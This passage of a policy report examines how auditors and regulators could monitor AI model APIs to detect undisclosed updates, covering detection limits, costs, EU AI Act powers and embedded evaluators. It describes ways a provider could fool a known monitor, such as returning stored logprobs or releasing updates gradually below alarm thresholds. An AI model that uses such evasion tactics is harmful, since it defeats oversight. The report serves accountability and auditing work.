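The limit applies only to changes large enough to meet the study's strict alarm rule. The limit on all changes is about 0.87 per endpoint-year if the monitor detects half of them, and 4.3 if it detects a tenth. There is no limit on changes that the monitor can't detect.

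The calculation also treats the 19 endpoints as independent, although a provider may install new serving software on all of them at once. The monitoring lasted about half a year, from June to December 2025. For changes that affect every endpoint at once, half a year without an alarm gives an upper limit of about six such changes a year.

To lower the limit to 0.1, an auditor would need about 30 endpoint-years of monitoring without an alarm, such as 30 endpoints monitored for a year. Where logprobs are available, the requests would cost less than $50 in total.

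The auditor can also use the register to interpret an absence of alarms. If the register lists five updates in a period when the monitor raised no alarms, the monitor evidently can't detect updates of that size. The absence of alarms is then no evidence against similar updates that the developer didn't register.

### What different users can do with an alarm

Researchers, regulators and auditors can all run the same monitor, but they have different powers to follow up an alarm:

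| | Independent researcher | Regulator | Auditor under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see the register and deployment logs | No | If the law lets it demand them | If the contract includes them |
| Can make the developer explain an alarm | No | Yes, within its legal powers | Only as the contract provides |
| Can publish the findings | Yes | Within confidentiality rules | Depends on the contract |
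| Can check whether a review took place | No | Yes, from the records | Yes, from the records |

Researchers can carry out only the first two steps and, by comparing their alarms with public changelogs, part of the third. They can publish an unexplained shift and ask about it, but the company doesn't have to answer.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and other information needed to show that they comply with the law. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a developer can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation if the information is insufficient. Martino Lena notes that the Commission can also request corrective measures.

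An alarm would let the AI Office ask a developer what changed on a particular endpoint between, say, 3 and 4 March. That is harder to answer vaguely than "Do you document your updates?", which a developer can answer with a copy of its policy. But the request has to concern compliance with the AI Act, and an alarm alone doesn't show that the developer broke a rule. The regulator also has to decide in advance how much change it will tolerate and what it will do if a change exceeds that limit. Chishti and colleagues make this point, that "detection alone is not governance", about businesses that monitor the models they use.

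Contracted auditors can see the most, if the developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information is not enough, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. A contracted auditor who ran all five steps every year would check more than the developer's paperwork, but would still depend on the developer for access.

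A company's own auditors could also do the matching. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a team could oversee severe risks. Internal auditors could see the logs every day and correct the register quickly, but outsiders would have to trust the company's account of what the auditors found.

### What monitoring adds to deployment logs

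A complete deployment log is better evidence than any alarm because it records the exact time and version of every update, including updates too small for a monitor to detect. An auditor with access to one should compare it with the register first.

Monitoring is still useful because the log may be incomplete. Engineers may bypass the usual deployment software in an emergency, or a company may give auditors the logs for only some of its servers. If an alarm matches no entry in the register or the log, the auditor has reason to look for records that the company hasn't provided.

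Monitoring can also detect faults that nobody deployed on purpose. In 2025, Anthropic's router sent requests to the wrong servers, and customers got worse answers. The log could have recorded every release correctly without showing this problem, but monitoring might have detected it.

Cryptographic checks could eventually make outside monitoring less important. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to verify a provider's computations without revealing the model's weights or internal calculations. It also points out that a provider can overcharge customers by misreporting the number of tokens, which output monitoring can't catch because it leaves no trace in the replies. Like the trusted hardware described earlier, verifiable computation needs the provider's cooperation, whereas anyone with an account can monitor an API.

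### Who would run the monitoring and pay for it

The requests themselves are cheap. In *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), even GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return logprobs, cost about $0.67 per audit, or about $245 a year if audited daily. The method asks factual questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, including some that the model consistently gets wrong, and compares the answers with a stored reference.

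Fang and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers that substitute another model. It detected all 155 substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, although with so few controls the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17 percent. It also flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. However, the test is meant to tolerate ordinary differences in how a model is deployed, so it may miss small updates. It could give auditors an affordable way to look for large changes in Astra, but these results don't show how well it would detect them.

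Paying staff to investigate alarms would cost far more than the requests. At the alarm rate in the logprob study, 500 endpoints would produce about 430 alarms a year. If each took one person a day to investigate, the work would require about two full-time employees.

A shared observatory, run by a single organization, could monitor many endpoints, store their replies and publish the alarms, so that each university or regulator wouldn't have to do the same work. Its archive would also preserve replies from closed models that providers have since replaced.

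With enough history, an observatory could also calculate two measures that Abraham and Bucknall leave to future work. The "persistence gap" is the share of retired versions that the provider withdrew without a notice. The "granularity gap" compares the number of changes to a service with the number of behavior changes the provider documented.

A provider could more easily recognize and deceive a well-known observatory. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider could return stored logprobs for the monitor's usual prompts. Storing them for every possible prompt would take too much memory, so the observatory could switch to longer prompts, at a higher cost. It could also send some requests through its members' ordinary accounts and compare the results. Chauvin and colleagues think that being caught giving the observatory special treatment would damage a provider's reputation more than an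 undisclosed update would.

The observatory would need secure funding and freedom to publish. A small research project may not last long enough to produce a useful record. DailyBench, for example, lasted only 40 days. Funding from developers would be more stable, but they would be paying to have themselves investigated. A regulator could reduce this conflict by collecting a fee from every developer and choosing the operator itself.

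A government institute could easily afford the work. The US testing center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). But the center has stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office. If the center couldn't publish its alerts, its monitoring would be of little use to anyone else.

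Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. The institute could monitor a public API without an agreement, but it would need an account and would see the model only after release.

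### Adoption by December 2026

As of December 2026, no regulator, auditor or embedded evaluator (an outside expert who works inside a developer) was known to have used this kind of monitoring to check an update register, though some may have done so without announcing it.

The AI Office came closest to the subject in its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq dates to 29 August 2026 and Mätzler to 24 August. Some of the questions were about how developers themselves monitor models already on the market, especially how people use them, but these questions did not cover outside checks for undisclosed updates.

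Regulators and developers have given more attention to access inside companies. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in AI laboratories. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on embedded evaluations. The call lists deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records among the things evaluators might need, and asks whether access should be continuous or periodic. It set no rules on these points, which were still under discussion.

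Anthropic had already gone further, announcing on 15 October that it had given equipment and office space in the company to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

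These terms would suit the last three steps of the matching procedure, if METR's access includes the register and the deployment logs. METR's team would be less suited to recording the alarms, because people working inside a company may learn about updates as they happen. A separate observatory could record the alarms without seeing the register and then send them to METR for matching.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

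One of the four is Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by a developer and publish the results. The claim "we review every update before release" would fit this approach well, because evaluators could disprove it by finding a single exception.

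### How far to rely on monitoring

The best argument for monitoring is that it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty about its records. An auditor can begin without permission and at little cost, and one confirmed update missing from the developer's register of updates shows that the register is incomplete. A developer that expects outside checks also has a reason to keep a better register, even if the monitor would miss many of its updates.

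The best argument against relying on monitoring is that an absence of alarms can give auditors and regulators false confidence. A developer that knows what triggers an alarm could release updates gradually enough to avoid one, and changes to safety filters or chatbots may never affect the monitored endpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most serious risks may arise during internal use, and that many depend as much on a company's procedures, including whether its own monitoring covers every deployment, as on the model.

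The argument against monitoring is stronger when it would replace access to a company's records. A regulator that has to choose should ask for the deployment logs and review records first, because they can include small and internal updates and are the only way to check whether an update was reviewed. If the regulator can have both, monitoring is worth adding because it costs little and tests whether those records are complete.

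If every alarm matches an entry and every entry has a proper review, the auditor can report that, along with the smallest change the monitor could detect, but can't certify that the developer declared and reviewed every update.
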